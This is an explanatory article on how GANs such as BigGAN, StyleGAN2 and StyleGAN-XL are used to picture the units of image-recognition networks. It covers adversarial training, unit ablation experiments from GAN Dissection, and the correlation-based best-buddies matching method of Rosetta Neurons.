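# How BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL are used to picture the concepts inside neural networks

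## What are BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, and what is a unit inside them?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Researchers built GANs to make realistic pictures, and some now also use them to show what the parts of other neural networks respond to. For example, one of the thousands of internal channels in an image classifier may become active wherever a photograph contains a dog's nose or a patch of red. If a channel inside a GAN is active in the same places, a researcher can search for GAN images that activate it strongly and look at them.

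Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues described this method in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), the central work on the subject. They compared three kinds of GAN (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) with five image-recognition networks and found channels whose activity matched across the networks. In June 2026, a team including some of the same researchers extended the comparison to much larger networks.

### Adversarial training

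*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the training method, which uses two networks. The generator G takes a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set rather than from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police.

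Both networks train on one quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z

V is high when D outputs values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this is called "minimax" because it has a minimisation in an outer loop and a maximisation in an inner loop. Completing the inner maximisation would take too much computation, so the 2014 algorithm alternates between improving D a little, using a batch of real and generated images, and improving G a little. The correction for G starts at D's output and passes back through D to the pixels of the generated image, then to G's weights. G never receives a real photograph as input, so all its information about photographs comes through D.

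For a fixed G, the best possible D outputs p/(p + q) for an image, where p is the density of real images at that point and q is the density of generated ones. With that D, V reaches its minimum, the ideal end point of the contest, only when the two densities are equal everywhere. D then outputs ½ for every image, and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so real networks aren't guaranteed to reach this point. The formula also gives G a weak training signal early on, when D outputs values close to 0 for nearly all generated images, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. StyleGAN2 uses a loss of this kind, and BigGAN uses a different variant, the hinge loss.

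After training, people usually keep G and discard D, because making an image takes only one pass through G. An experiment on BigGAN suggests that discarding D loses little of general use. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) gave their discriminators real photographs and counted how many they classified as real. Accuracy was above 98% on photographs from the training set but only 50 to 55% on new ones, no better than guessing. The discriminators had memorised the training set, which the researchers considered compatible with D's role of supplying a learning signal to G.

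The recognition networks in the unit-matching work are separate from the GANs. Papers often call them "discriminative models", a term that is easy to confuse with a GAN's discriminator.

### BigGAN: noise and a class label in every block

BigGAN generates pictures of any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard computer vision training set of labelled photographs. Brock and colleagues built it largely by scaling up earlier GANs, using two to four times as many parameters and eight times as many images per training step.

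To generate a 256 × 256 picture of a briard, a sheepdog with its own ImageNet class, BigGAN takes the class label and a code z of 140 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It converts the label into a learned vector of 128 numbers and splits z into seven chunks of 20. A linear layer takes the first chunk joined to the class vector and produces a 4 × 4 grid with 1,536 values at each position. The grid then passes through six blocks of convolutions. A convolution computes each new value as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the previous grid, using the same weights at every position. Each block doubles the grid's width and height, and together the six blocks enlarge it to 256 × 256 and reduce the number of values per position to 96. A final convolution turns those 96 values into red, green and blue.

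Each of the six remaining chunks of z goes to a different block. The block joins its chunk to the class vector and uses the two to compute a gain and a bias for every channel. A channel is one of the values stored at each position, taken across the whole grid. The block multiplies the channel by the gain and adds the bias. The noise and the label can therefore both influence coarse layout in the early blocks and texture in the late ones. A later version, BigGAN-deep, has four times as many layers and sends all 128 numbers of z to every block.

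Brock and colleagues also found that, after training, redrawing z whenever one of its values was far from zero improved individual images but made the set less varied. Typical pictures therefore lie near the centre of BigGAN's latent space, with unusual ones further out.

### StyleGAN2: from z to w

StyleGAN2 takes no class label. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) trained a separate copy for each kind of picture, including faces, cars, churches, cats and horses.

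StyleGAN2 starts from a code z of 512 numbers. Eight fully connected layers, called the mapping network, turn z into a second vector w, also of 512 numbers. The synthesis network, which makes the picture, receives w but not z. It begins with a learned 4 × 4 grid that is the same for every picture, so differences between pictures come from w, apart from some random noise that varies the detail. Z and W are the spaces of possible codes z and w. Properties of the picture are less entangled in W than in Z, which makes it easier to change one without changing others. BigGAN has no equivalent of W.

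The vector w acts by rescaling channels. For each convolution, a learned transformation of w gives one scale s per input channel, and the network multiplies every weight that reads from that channel by s. It then divides all the weights that feed one output channel by the square root of the sum of their squares, plus a tiny constant for numerical safety. For example, suppose an output channel reads from two input channels with weights 3 and 4, and w sets their scales to 2 and 0.5. The products are 6 and 2, which become about 0.95 and 0.32 after the division. The second channel had the larger weight before, but now the first channel's weight is three times as large as the second's. Because of the division, the total strength of the output stays roughly fixed, and w changes only the mixture of input channels.

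The division replaced a step in the original StyleGAN that normalised every channel by its own measured statistics. Most of that network's images contained blobs that looked like water droplets. Even when the blobs were easy to miss in the image, they were present in all the channels from the 64 × 64 grid upwards. Karras and colleagues traced them to the normalisation, and replacing it removed them from both the images and the channels. This makes channels easier to compare across networks, because a bright spot common to every channel would distort the comparison.

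StyleGAN2 also adds a term in training that encourages a step of fixed size in W to change the image by a fixed amount, wherever the step begins. The resulting smoother generator turned out to be much easier to run in reverse, from a given image back to a code, which is called GAN inversion.

### StyleGAN-XL: a StyleGAN for all of ImageNet

Early attempts to train a StyleGAN on ImageNet went badly. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) concluded in *StyleGAN-XL* that the main obstacle was the training procedure, although some people had suspected that the architecture was too restrictive for such varied pictures. StyleGAN-XL's generator is built from the layers of StyleGAN3, a successor of StyleGAN2, but is trained differently.

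To picture a briard, StyleGAN-XL starts from a z of only 64 numbers. Sauer and colleagues reduced it from 512 because ImageNet's pictures are estimated to vary along only about 40 independent dimensions. StyleGAN-XL also uses a class vector, whose initial value is the average of the features that EfficientNet-lite0, a small pretrained classifier, computes for photographs of that class. The mapping network turns z and the class vector into a w of 512 numbers, which rescales the convolutions much as in StyleGAN2. In StyleGAN-XL, w encodes the breed of dog as well as the pose and the background.

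In StyleGAN-XL, generated and real images first pass through two pretrained recognition networks with fixed weights. One is convolutional and the other is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Eight small discriminators then work on the networks' features instead of raw pixels. A third pretrained network, a classifier, adds a penalty when it fails to assign the generated image to the requested class. Sauer and colleagues also trained the generator by progressive growing. It first learned to make images of 16 × 16 pixels with 11 layers. Each time they doubled the resolution, they removed the last two layers, added seven new ones and froze the rest.

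The StyleGAN-XL paper reports how much each change contributed in short training runs at 128 × 128 pixels, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures the distance between the features that a classifier called InceptionV3 computes for real images and for generated ones, so lower is better. Plain StyleGAN3 scored 53.57. Discriminators on pretrained features, together with the shorter z, lowered the score to 22.98. The class vectors and progressive growing lowered it to 19.51, the second recognition network to 12.43, and the classifier penalty to 12.24. Most of the improvement came from the pretrained features. Progressive growing barely changed the score, but it made training at high resolutions much shorter.

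StyleGAN-XL learned from signals that had passed through several pretrained recognition networks, while BigGAN and StyleGAN2 learned without any. If a channel in StyleGAN-XL matches a channel in a classifier, some of the similarity may therefore come from that training, which is not a concern for a match with BigGAN.

### Image quality and coverage

The table gives the size of each generator's code and the FID scores that Brock and colleagues, Karras and colleagues, and Sauer and colleagues published for the three generators. These scores are historical and don't measure the best image generators of 2026.

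| Generator | Training set | Resolution | Latent code | FID (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 256 × 256 | z: 140 numbers, plus class | 8.7 (2018) |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 256 × 256 | z: 128 numbers, plus class | 6.9 (2018) |
| StyleGAN2 | LSUN cats | 256 × 256 | z: 512, w: 512 | 6.93 (2019) |
| StyleGAN2 | LSUN horses | 256 × 256 | z: 512, w: 512 | 3.43 (2019) |
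| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 256 × 256 | z: 64, plus class; w: 512 | 2.30 (2022) |

LSUN is a large collection of photographs sorted by category. *Rosetta Neurons* uses generators with these training sets and resolutions, except that it lists its horse generator at 512 × 512. It does not specify which version of BigGAN it used.

FID scores for different training sets are not directly comparable, because horses are an easier subject than a thousand classes at once. Even on one training set, generators with the same FID can differ in ways that matter to a viewer. Karras and colleagues showed two cat generators that both had an FID of 8.53, though one produced cat-shaped objects noticeably more often. StyleGAN-XL might also have an unfair advantage, because its training used classifiers and FID is computed with one. Sauer and colleagues checked this by repeating the measurement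 with an untrained Inception network. StyleGAN-XL scored 7.06 and BigGAN 75.24, so the shared use of classifiers does not fully explain StyleGAN-XL's lead.

For showing concepts, the range of pictures a generator can make matters at least as much as their quality. A StyleGAN2 trained only on cats can make only cats. It may share channels for ears, noses or outlines with a recognition network, but none of its latent codes produces a church, so it cannot illustrate a channel that responds to steeples. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL were trained on a thousand classes, although neither covers them completely. Sauer and colleagues measured recall, which is roughly the share of real images a generator can reproduce, and reported 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.28 for BigGAN at 256 × 256 pixels. Coverage also varies between classes. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN did better with dogs, which are common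 in ImageNet and recognisable by texture, than with crowds.

### Why researchers still use GANs for this

GANs are no longer the default generator, even in this line of research. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models, which make images by removing noise, for all their vision experiments. In their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) still credit GANs with latent spaces rich in meaning, but call GAN training notoriously unstable.

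Unstable training matters little to someone who downloads a trained generator, and a trained GAN has two practical advantages. First, it makes an image in a single pass, so each channel has exactly one pattern of activity per image, whereas an ordinary diffusion model takes many steps and produces a new pattern at each. (The 2026 study avoids this by using one-step diffusion models.) Second, its code is short. Searching for the right image among codes of 64 to 512 numbers is far easier than searching all possible settings of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour image.

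### Units and activation maps

In *Rosetta Neurons* a unit, or neuron, is one channel of one layer. BigGAN's second block offers a concrete case. In the 256-pixel model its output is a grid of 16 × 16 positions with 768 channels, which makes 768 units. (By coincidence the layer holds 196,608 numbers, as many as the finished picture.)

When BigGAN generates an image of a briard, each of these units produces 256 values, one for each position of the grid. This grid of values is the unit's activation map for that image. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture about 16 pixels square, so a researcher can colour the grid by value, enlarge it and lay it over the picture as a heatmap. If the values are high at a few positions near the top and close to zero elsewhere, the bright area might fall on the dog's ears. A different z gives a different dog and a different activation map, but the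 unit's weights stay the same.

A unit in a recognition model is defined the same way, except that its activation map depends on the input image instead of a latent code. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues read the values after each layer's nonlinearity (a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero), where they found the maps more distinct. The definition also works for vision transformers, which hold a vector of numbers for each patch of the image. The patches form a grid, so the values of one coordinate across all the patches make an activation map. Dravid and colleagues use the coordinates in the wide middle layer of each transformer block's multilayer perceptron as units.

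BigGAN's first linear layer and its six blocks have 5,280 output channels in total, not counting the layers inside the blocks. These units need not correspond to anything a person could name. A unit might respond to ears, to several unrelated things, or to no recognisable pattern.

### The recognition models

The five recognition models in *Rosetta Neurons* differ mainly in how they were trained. One is a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs. Two more, another ResNet50 and a vision transformer, were trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. MAE (masked autoencoder) is a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, also without labels. The fifth, the ResNet50 version of CLIP, was trained on images paired with text from the web.

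All five take images of 224 × 224 pixels. All except CLIP were trained on the ImageNet collection, as were BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL. A unit that appears in both DINO and one of those GANs may therefore reflect what ImageNet contains as well as what the visual world contains. A match that includes CLIP is better evidence that the unit reflects the visual world.

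## Why can a generator show a concept that a recognition model can only detect?

A unit in a classifier and a unit in a generator can have activation maps that look much the same, but a classifier computes its units from a finished image, while a generator computes its units first and then computes the image from them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give the example of a generator unit that is active wherever a lampshade appears. The unit is part of the computation that draws the lampshades. It can't be detecting them, because the image doesn't exist yet when the unit becomes active.

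The case for using generators to picture the units of recognition models starts from this difference:

1. In a recognition model, the image determines a unit's activity. A researcher has to infer what the unit responds to from the images that activate it.
2. In a generator, a unit's activity helps to determine the image, so changing the unit changes the pixels.
3. Some units in a generator and in a recognition model are active in the same places of the same images.
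4. An image that the generator makes with its unit active therefore shows what the recognition model's unit responds to.

The order of computation follows from the design of the networks, but the rest of the argument needs evidence. Changing a generator's unit might only smear the picture, so experiments must show whether a few units control something recognisable, such as trees. Researchers also test whether matching units exist by correlating activation maps, without using labels.

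Two well-matched units might respond to different things and be active in the same places only because those things usually occur together. *Rosetta Neurons* includes a picture of a dog whose tongue isn't visible, in which matched units of StyleGAN-XL and DINO are active where the tongue would normally be. Those units may respond to the surroundings of a tongue as much as to the tongue itself.

### What a recognition model's units reveal on their own

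Researchers can learn a good deal about a recognition unit without a generator. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues examined VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. One of its units was active on aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, not objects. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on the unit's activity separated the two aeroplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

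That is strong evidence of a link with aeroplanes, but someone first had to think of aeroplanes and get labelled pictures of them. A unit that responded to long metallic shapes against the sky might also do well on this test.

The researchers also switched off the four units, out of 512 in the classifier's last convolutional layer, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. These units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and to 53.5% when they switched off the top 20. The units therefore play a causal role in the classification, but switching them off changes only the classifier's score and leaves the photograph the same. To get a picture out of a classifier, a researcher has to search for an image that strongly activates a unit, a method called activation maximisation.

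### Labelling a generator's units

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether small groups of units in a generator control recognisable objects. They used Progressive GANs, an earlier design by part of the team behind StyleGAN2. A Progressive GAN turns a code of 512 numbers into a 256 × 256 picture through 15 convolutional layers. Each model was trained to make one type of scene from the LSUN collection: churches, living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens, dining rooms or conference rooms. Most of the experiments were on the fourth layer, which has 512 units on a grid of 8 × 8 positions.

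Their first step was to find units whose activity coincides with a type of object. They adapted a method for recognition models that Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe as giving units meaningful labels. To compare a unit with the concept "tree", the researchers generate an image, enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, which assigns labels to the pixels of an image, then marks every pixel that belongs to a tree. The score is the overlap between the two masks, called intersection over union (IoU):

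IoU = average number of pixels in both masks ÷ average number of pixels in at least one mask

The averages are taken over images from many random codes. Suppose that in one image the unit's mask covers 8,000 pixels, the tree mask covers 10,000, and 6,000 pixels are in both. Then 12,000 pixels are in at least one mask, and the IoU for that image alone is 0.5. If a second image has no trees but the unit is active over 2,000 pixels, the average overlap is 3,000 pixels and the average union is 7,000, so the IoU falls to about 0.43. A unit's IoU is therefore lower if it is active where there are no trees, as well as if it misses trees that are there.

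The threshold differs for each pair of unit and concept. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that made the unit's mask most informative about the tree mask. This threshold maximises the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy, measured on a separate set of images.

In the dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit wasn't tied to one pattern of pixels. A unit in the living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These scores are far from 1, but an 8 × 8 grid is too coarse to trace a sofa's outline. In the same layers, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 matched sofas.

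What the units matched depended on their layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while those from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A researcher should therefore look for sofa units in the middle of this network and texture units near the end.

To compare the automatic labels with human ones, Bau and colleagues showed people the images that most activated each of 512 living-room units and collected 3,728 descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels as accurate. One of the five failures shows that judging a unit from a few images can mislead. People called the unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but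 over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

### Switching units off and forcing them on

A high IoU shows only that a unit and an object occur together. To test for a causal effect, Bau and colleagues changed units while the generator was making an image. They either set a group of units to zero (ablation) or forced the group to a high constant value (insertion). The constant was each unit's average activity where the object was present. They left the other units in the layer alone, and the remaining layers turned the altered grid into a picture.

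The average causal effect of a group of units on an object compares the two interventions:

causal effect = average presence of the object after insertion − average presence after ablation

The segmentation network measures how much of the object is present, and dividing by the object's usual frequency makes rare and common objects comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 5% of the tested pixels, but 12% after insertion and 2% after ablation. The difference is 10 percentage points, and dividing by 5 gives a normalised effect of 2. If the units were active where trees appear but did not help draw them, tree coverage would stay near 5% after both interventions, and the effect would be about 0.

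Objects usually depended on several units, so the researchers looked for groups of 20. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try, so they gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly they intervened on it. They started from the IoU scores and adjusted all the numbers together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that favoured small groups. Then they kept the 20 units with the largest numbers.

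Ablating such groups in the conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggested, but did not separately test, that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph contains it, since the generator then has no alternative to drawing it.

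In the 2020 paper, ablating the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. So the units that matched trees helped to draw them, and their effect was fairly specific.

However, other units could draw the same object. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive. A picture made by activating one unit can therefore show what that unit contributes, but not everything the generator uses to represent windows.

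### Doors depend on where they go

Insertion gave less uniform results than ablation. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to the same high values at a single position of the grid. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and style suited the building. It worked best where there was already a window, and it also worked on brick walls. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

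The researchers followed the inserted signal through the later layers to see where it was lost. The change grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12, but it grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers combine the signal from the door units with signals from their surroundings, which can largely cancel it. In 2018 the team could not explain how the network does this.

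The result makes it harder to say that a unit has a picture of its own. Twenty door units with fixed values can produce many different doors, and in some places they produce none. To learn what the units contribute, a researcher has to compare several images and find what they have in common.

### Removing flaws from the pictures

Some units contributed to defects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit in the fourth layer and, in about ten minutes, flagged 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. They then ablated those units and compared the resulting images with the originals and with images produced after ablating 20 random units.

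| Images | FID (lower is better) | Share of judgements that preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

As a control, the random ablation shows that switching off 20 arbitrary units doesn't improve the images. The FID scores come from images that strongly activated the flagged units, so they overstate how much a typical picture would improve. *On the Units of GANs*, a summary by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), reports somewhat different figures for the same kind of repair, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%, but the relative improvement is similar.

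Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found problems with this repair when they returned to Progressive GANs in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. Several units often shared one type of flaw, so a short list could miss some of them. Ablating more units gradually removed a stain from a picture of a church but also damaged the trees and the building. To limit the damage, the researchers weakened the flagged units over several early layers instead of setting them to zero in one.

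In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) ran a similar test on StyleGAN2. They ablated single positions within channels instead of whole channels, and chose positions that were active in at most 30% of images. Ablating these positions in three early layers of a face generator lowered the FID of the repaired images from 48.9 to 29.6, while random ablation in the same layers raised it to 178.0. Ablating the frequently active positions made the faces collapse.

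Direct edits can therefore work in StyleGAN2, at least when they remove activity that is absent from most images. But the rarely active positions also contributed to unusual details. Ablating them in later layers removed most of one picture's background and changed the person's hairstyle.

### What the labels leave out

The results of *GAN Dissection* depend on the segmentation network, both for labelling units and for measuring their causal effects. The network could label 336 types of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. A unit that responded to anything else had no suitable label. For example, one living-room unit consistently responded to white stripes at the top and bottom of pictures, as in a letterboxed film. People could easily describe this unit, but the method gave it no confident label.

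Unrealistic images caused a different problem. When the team applied the method to an older bedroom generator, the segmentation network detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted pictures of bedrooms. The team removed these false labels by ignoring units whose top images had an FID of 55 or higher. The segmentation is imperfect even on ordinary photographs. The 2020 paper, which used the same network, gives its mean IoU as 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a low score for a unit may reflect a segmentation error.

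Labels are also unreliable for matching units between networks, because two units with the same label may behave differently. The 2020 paper applied similar labels to both VGG-16 and Progressive GANs and found tree units in both, but a tree unit in one network might be active on whole trees and one in the other only on foliage. *Rosetta Neurons* criticises *GAN Dissection* for using a fixed list of classes and examining only one generator at a time. Comparing activation maps directly avoids both limits and can also find matches for contours, shading or skin tone.

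### Why direct edits are harder in large generators

The interventions in *GAN Dissection* are the clearest evidence that a generator's units cause parts of its pictures, but they were done on generators that each make one type of scene. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that editing units directly creates artifacts in large GANs trained on diverse images. It mentions this briefly, from the researchers' experience, and gives no measured comparison, so we don't know how often or at what strength the edits fail.

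There is a good theoretical reason to expect that changing a generator's units may cause artifacts in the picture. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* that an intervention can give a layer a combination of values that no latent code would produce. For example, a very high value in one unit may push units in the next layer to their limits. The remaining layers then receive input unlike any they processed in training.

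The output of BigGAN's second block has 196,608 values, but for a given class they all depend on a code of only 140 numbers, so BigGAN can produce only a tiny part of the possible combinations. Changing one unit while holding the others fixed will usually give a combination outside that part. The same problem exists in principle for a generator of churches, but removing a tree may damage a church picture less than a similar change damages a picture from a thousand-class generator.

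Editing BigGAN directly can still work. Besserve and colleagues grouped channels by the areas of the picture they influenced, without using labels. They then generated two images with BigGAN-deep and copied the values of one group of channels from the first image into the second. One result of mixing a koala with a teddy bear this way was a plausible teddy bear in a tree. Unlike a constant chosen by hand, the copied values had at least occurred together in a real run of the generator. The copy is guaranteed to be safe only if the group can vary independently of the other channels. Besserve and colleagues concluded that single units may often be too small to edit separately.

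*Rosetta Neurons* searches for a new latent code that produces the wanted activity, rather than setting units by hand. Every layer then holds values that the generator can produce from some code, which makes artifacts less likely. But a new code changes many units at once, so a change in the picture may come from the chosen unit or from any of the others that changed with it. An ablation avoids this problem because the researcher knows exactly which units differ between the two pictures.

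## How are units shared by a GAN and a recognition model found?

To picture a recognition model's unit with a GAN, a researcher first needs a GAN unit that is active in the same places in the same images. BigGAN's first layer and blocks have 5,280 output channels, and a ResNet50 has 3,840 even counting only the outputs of its four main stages, so there are about 20 million possible pairs. *Rosetta Neurons* describes an automatic search that compares all of them without labels.

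With one GAN and one recognition model, the search has six steps:

1. Draw random latent codes (the researchers used 1,600) and generate an image from each.
2. While the GAN makes each image, record the activation maps of all its units.
3. Feed the same images to the recognition model and record the activation maps of all its units.
4. Take one unit from each network and resize their maps to a common grid.
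5. Compute the correlation between the two units over every position of every image. Repeat this for all other pairs.
6. Keep the pairs in which each unit is among the other's five most correlated units in the opposite network.

The researchers then repeat the search with other recognition models, keep the GAN units that have a match in every one, and group the near-duplicates.

Step 4 is necessary because grid sizes differ between layers. For example, the last stage of a ResNet50 has 7 × 7 positions, while BigGAN's second block has 16 × 16. The researchers enlarge the smaller map to match the larger grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest old values. The enlarged map is smooth but contains no more detail than the original.

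The search is fairly quick. In one test, matching DINO's transformer with a StyleGAN3 that makes faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels took 45 minutes on 1,000 images.

### Correlation over images and positions

Two units can respond to the same thing on different numerical scales, so comparing their raw values would be misleading. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) therefore used correlation in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an ImageNet classifier from different random starting weights, then correlated units in the same layer of different copies. They also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, but seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

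*Rosetta Neurons* applies the idea to networks with different designs and lets a unit match one in any layer. Let a(i, x) be the value of a GAN unit at position x of image i, and b(i, x) the value of a recognition unit at the same place. With n images and a grid of m × m positions, there are N = n × m² pairs of values. The formulas are as follows, where Σ means the sum over all images and positions:

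mean of a: ā = Σ a(i, x) ÷ N

variance of a: var(a) = Σ (a(i, x) − ā)² ÷ (N − 1)

correlation: r(a, b) = Σ (a(i, x) − ā)(b(i, x) − b̄) ÷ [(N − 1) × √(var(a) × var(b))]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when one unit's values are a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's, and near 0 when the units have no linear relationship. On a 16 × 16 grid with 1,600 images, each correlation uses 409,600 pairs of values.

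Suppose an image has four positions, where GAN unit A has the values (0, 0, 2, 6) and recognition unit B has (1, 1, 2, 4). Both have a mean of 2, so their deviations from the mean are (−2, −2, 0, 4) and (−1, −1, 0, 2). Multiplying these position by position and adding the products gives 12. The variances are 8 and 2, so the denominator is 3 × √16 = 12, and the correlation is 1. The units correlate perfectly despite their different scales because each value of B is 1 more than half the matching value of A.

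Recognition unit C has the values (4, 1, 1, 2), with the same mean and variance as B. Its deviations are (2, −1, −1, 0). Their products with A's deviations add up to −2, so the correlation is −2 ÷ 12, or about −0.17. C is most active at the first position, where A is inactive.

The formula printed in *Rosetta Neurons* leaves out the factor N − 1, so A and B would score 3 instead of 1. Because N depends on the grid, the formula as printed would give pairs of units on fine grids higher scores just for having more positions. The paper also calls the correlation a "distance" and selects the units with the smallest values, which, taken literally, would match each unit with those most opposed to it. It must mean the largest values of the standard formula, because it defines matching units as positively correlated and names the measure as Pearson correlation. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues gave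 the formula with its normalising factor.

The mean covers the whole set of images, not each image separately. To match well, two units must be active in the same images and in the same places within them. A unit that was equally active all over every snowy picture and inactive in the rest could still have a good match, even though none of its individual maps would show a pattern.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

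Every unit has a most correlated unit in the other network, even if no unit there resembles it. When Li and colleagues matched each first-layer unit with its most correlated unit in another copy of the classifier, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and the weakest pairs had little in common.

Requiring a one-to-one assignment doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues suggest a case in which one network uses six units for faces and another uses five. Five pairs match well, but the sixth unit must be paired with a unit that has almost nothing to do with faces.

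*Rosetta Neurons* instead uses a rule from work on finding an object from one picture in another. In *Best-Buddies Similarity*, Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016) represented image regions as sets of points and counted only "best buddies", pairs in which each point was the other's nearest neighbour. Points on the object often had a best buddy in the second picture, while points on a changed background usually had none.

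To see how the rule works for units, add a second GAN unit to the example, E = (1, 0, 3, 4). The correlations are:

| GAN unit | Recognition unit B | Recognition unit C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| E | 0.90 | −0.13 |

Suppose the search considers only each unit's single closest partner and keeps a pair only when the match is mutual. A and B are each other's closest partners, so the search keeps that pair. E's closest partner is also B, with a correlation of 0.90, but B's closest partner is A, so the search rejects the pair of E and B. C's closest partner is E, despite their negative correlation, but E's closest partner is B, so C has no match.

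The general rule allows each unit K partners. For a GAN G and a recognition model R, the set of best buddies is:

BB(G, R; K) = all pairs (j, k) in which k is among the K units of R most correlated with j, and j is among the K units of G most correlated with k

With K = 5, B could keep both A and E. This is useful when a GAN has several similar units, because with K = 1 B could keep only one of them, and tiny differences would determine which. But a larger K also makes the test less strict. Dravid and colleagues used K = 1 in 2026.

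The rule depends only on rank. *Rosetta Neurons* does not describe a minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair could pass if each unit was among the other's five best matches. The paper defends the rule by citing a result from the best-buddies work of Oron and colleagues, that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. They proved this for independent points on a line. The units of a trained network are not independent draws, so the result supports the rule only by analogy. Oron and colleagues also noted that best buddies in two pictures don't always show the same part of the object.

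### From pairs to a dictionary of concepts

To find units shared by all five recognition models, the researchers combine the matches through the GAN:

S = all sets (j, k₁, …, k₅) in which the pair (j, kᵢ) belongs to BB(G, Rᵢ; 5) for each recognition model Rᵢ

A GAN unit stays in the dictionary only if it has at least one match in every recognition model. Each additional recognition model can therefore remove GAN units from the dictionary but never add any.

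The search doesn't compare the recognition units in a set with one another, and two units that both correlate with the GAN unit may not correlate with each other. If each correlates with the GAN unit at 0.7, their correlation with each other could be as low as about zero. If each correlates at 0.9, it must be at least 0.62. The strength of the individual matches therefore affects how much the six units in a set can differ, but the paper doesn't list these values.

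Several of the remaining GAN units may have nearly the same activation maps. For example, more than one may be active on edges or on faces. The researchers find these duplicates by running the same search on the GAN paired with itself. If two of its units are best buddies, the researchers put their sets into one cluster, and they call each cluster a concept.

The clusters are identified only by number. Human judgement is used only in the final step, when the researchers display the activation maps over a few example images so that a person can decide what each cluster seems to respond to.

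### What the 2023 search found

The search typically found around 50 concepts per dataset. The paper's dictionaries cover cats and horses generated by StyleGAN2, and several ImageNet classes generated by StyleGAN-XL, including briards, goldfish, churches and espresso.

One dictionary is for the tench, a freshwater fish. In the example picture, some shared units are active on the fish and others on a person's head, hand and shirt. The class label covers only the fish, so the networks must have developed the other units without a label for them. Some units match visual properties such as contour, shading and skin tone instead of objects.

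The paper shows matches for these combinations of networks:

| Generator | Recognition models |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (cats, horses) | All five |
| StyleGAN-XL (ImageNet) | All five |
| BigGAN (ImageNet) | DINO ResNet50, CLIP ResNet50 |
| StyleGAN3 (faces) | DINO transformer |

The StyleGAN2 matches are particularly informative because StyleGAN2, unlike StyleGAN-XL, was trained without pretrained recognition networks, yet it has units that match all five models.

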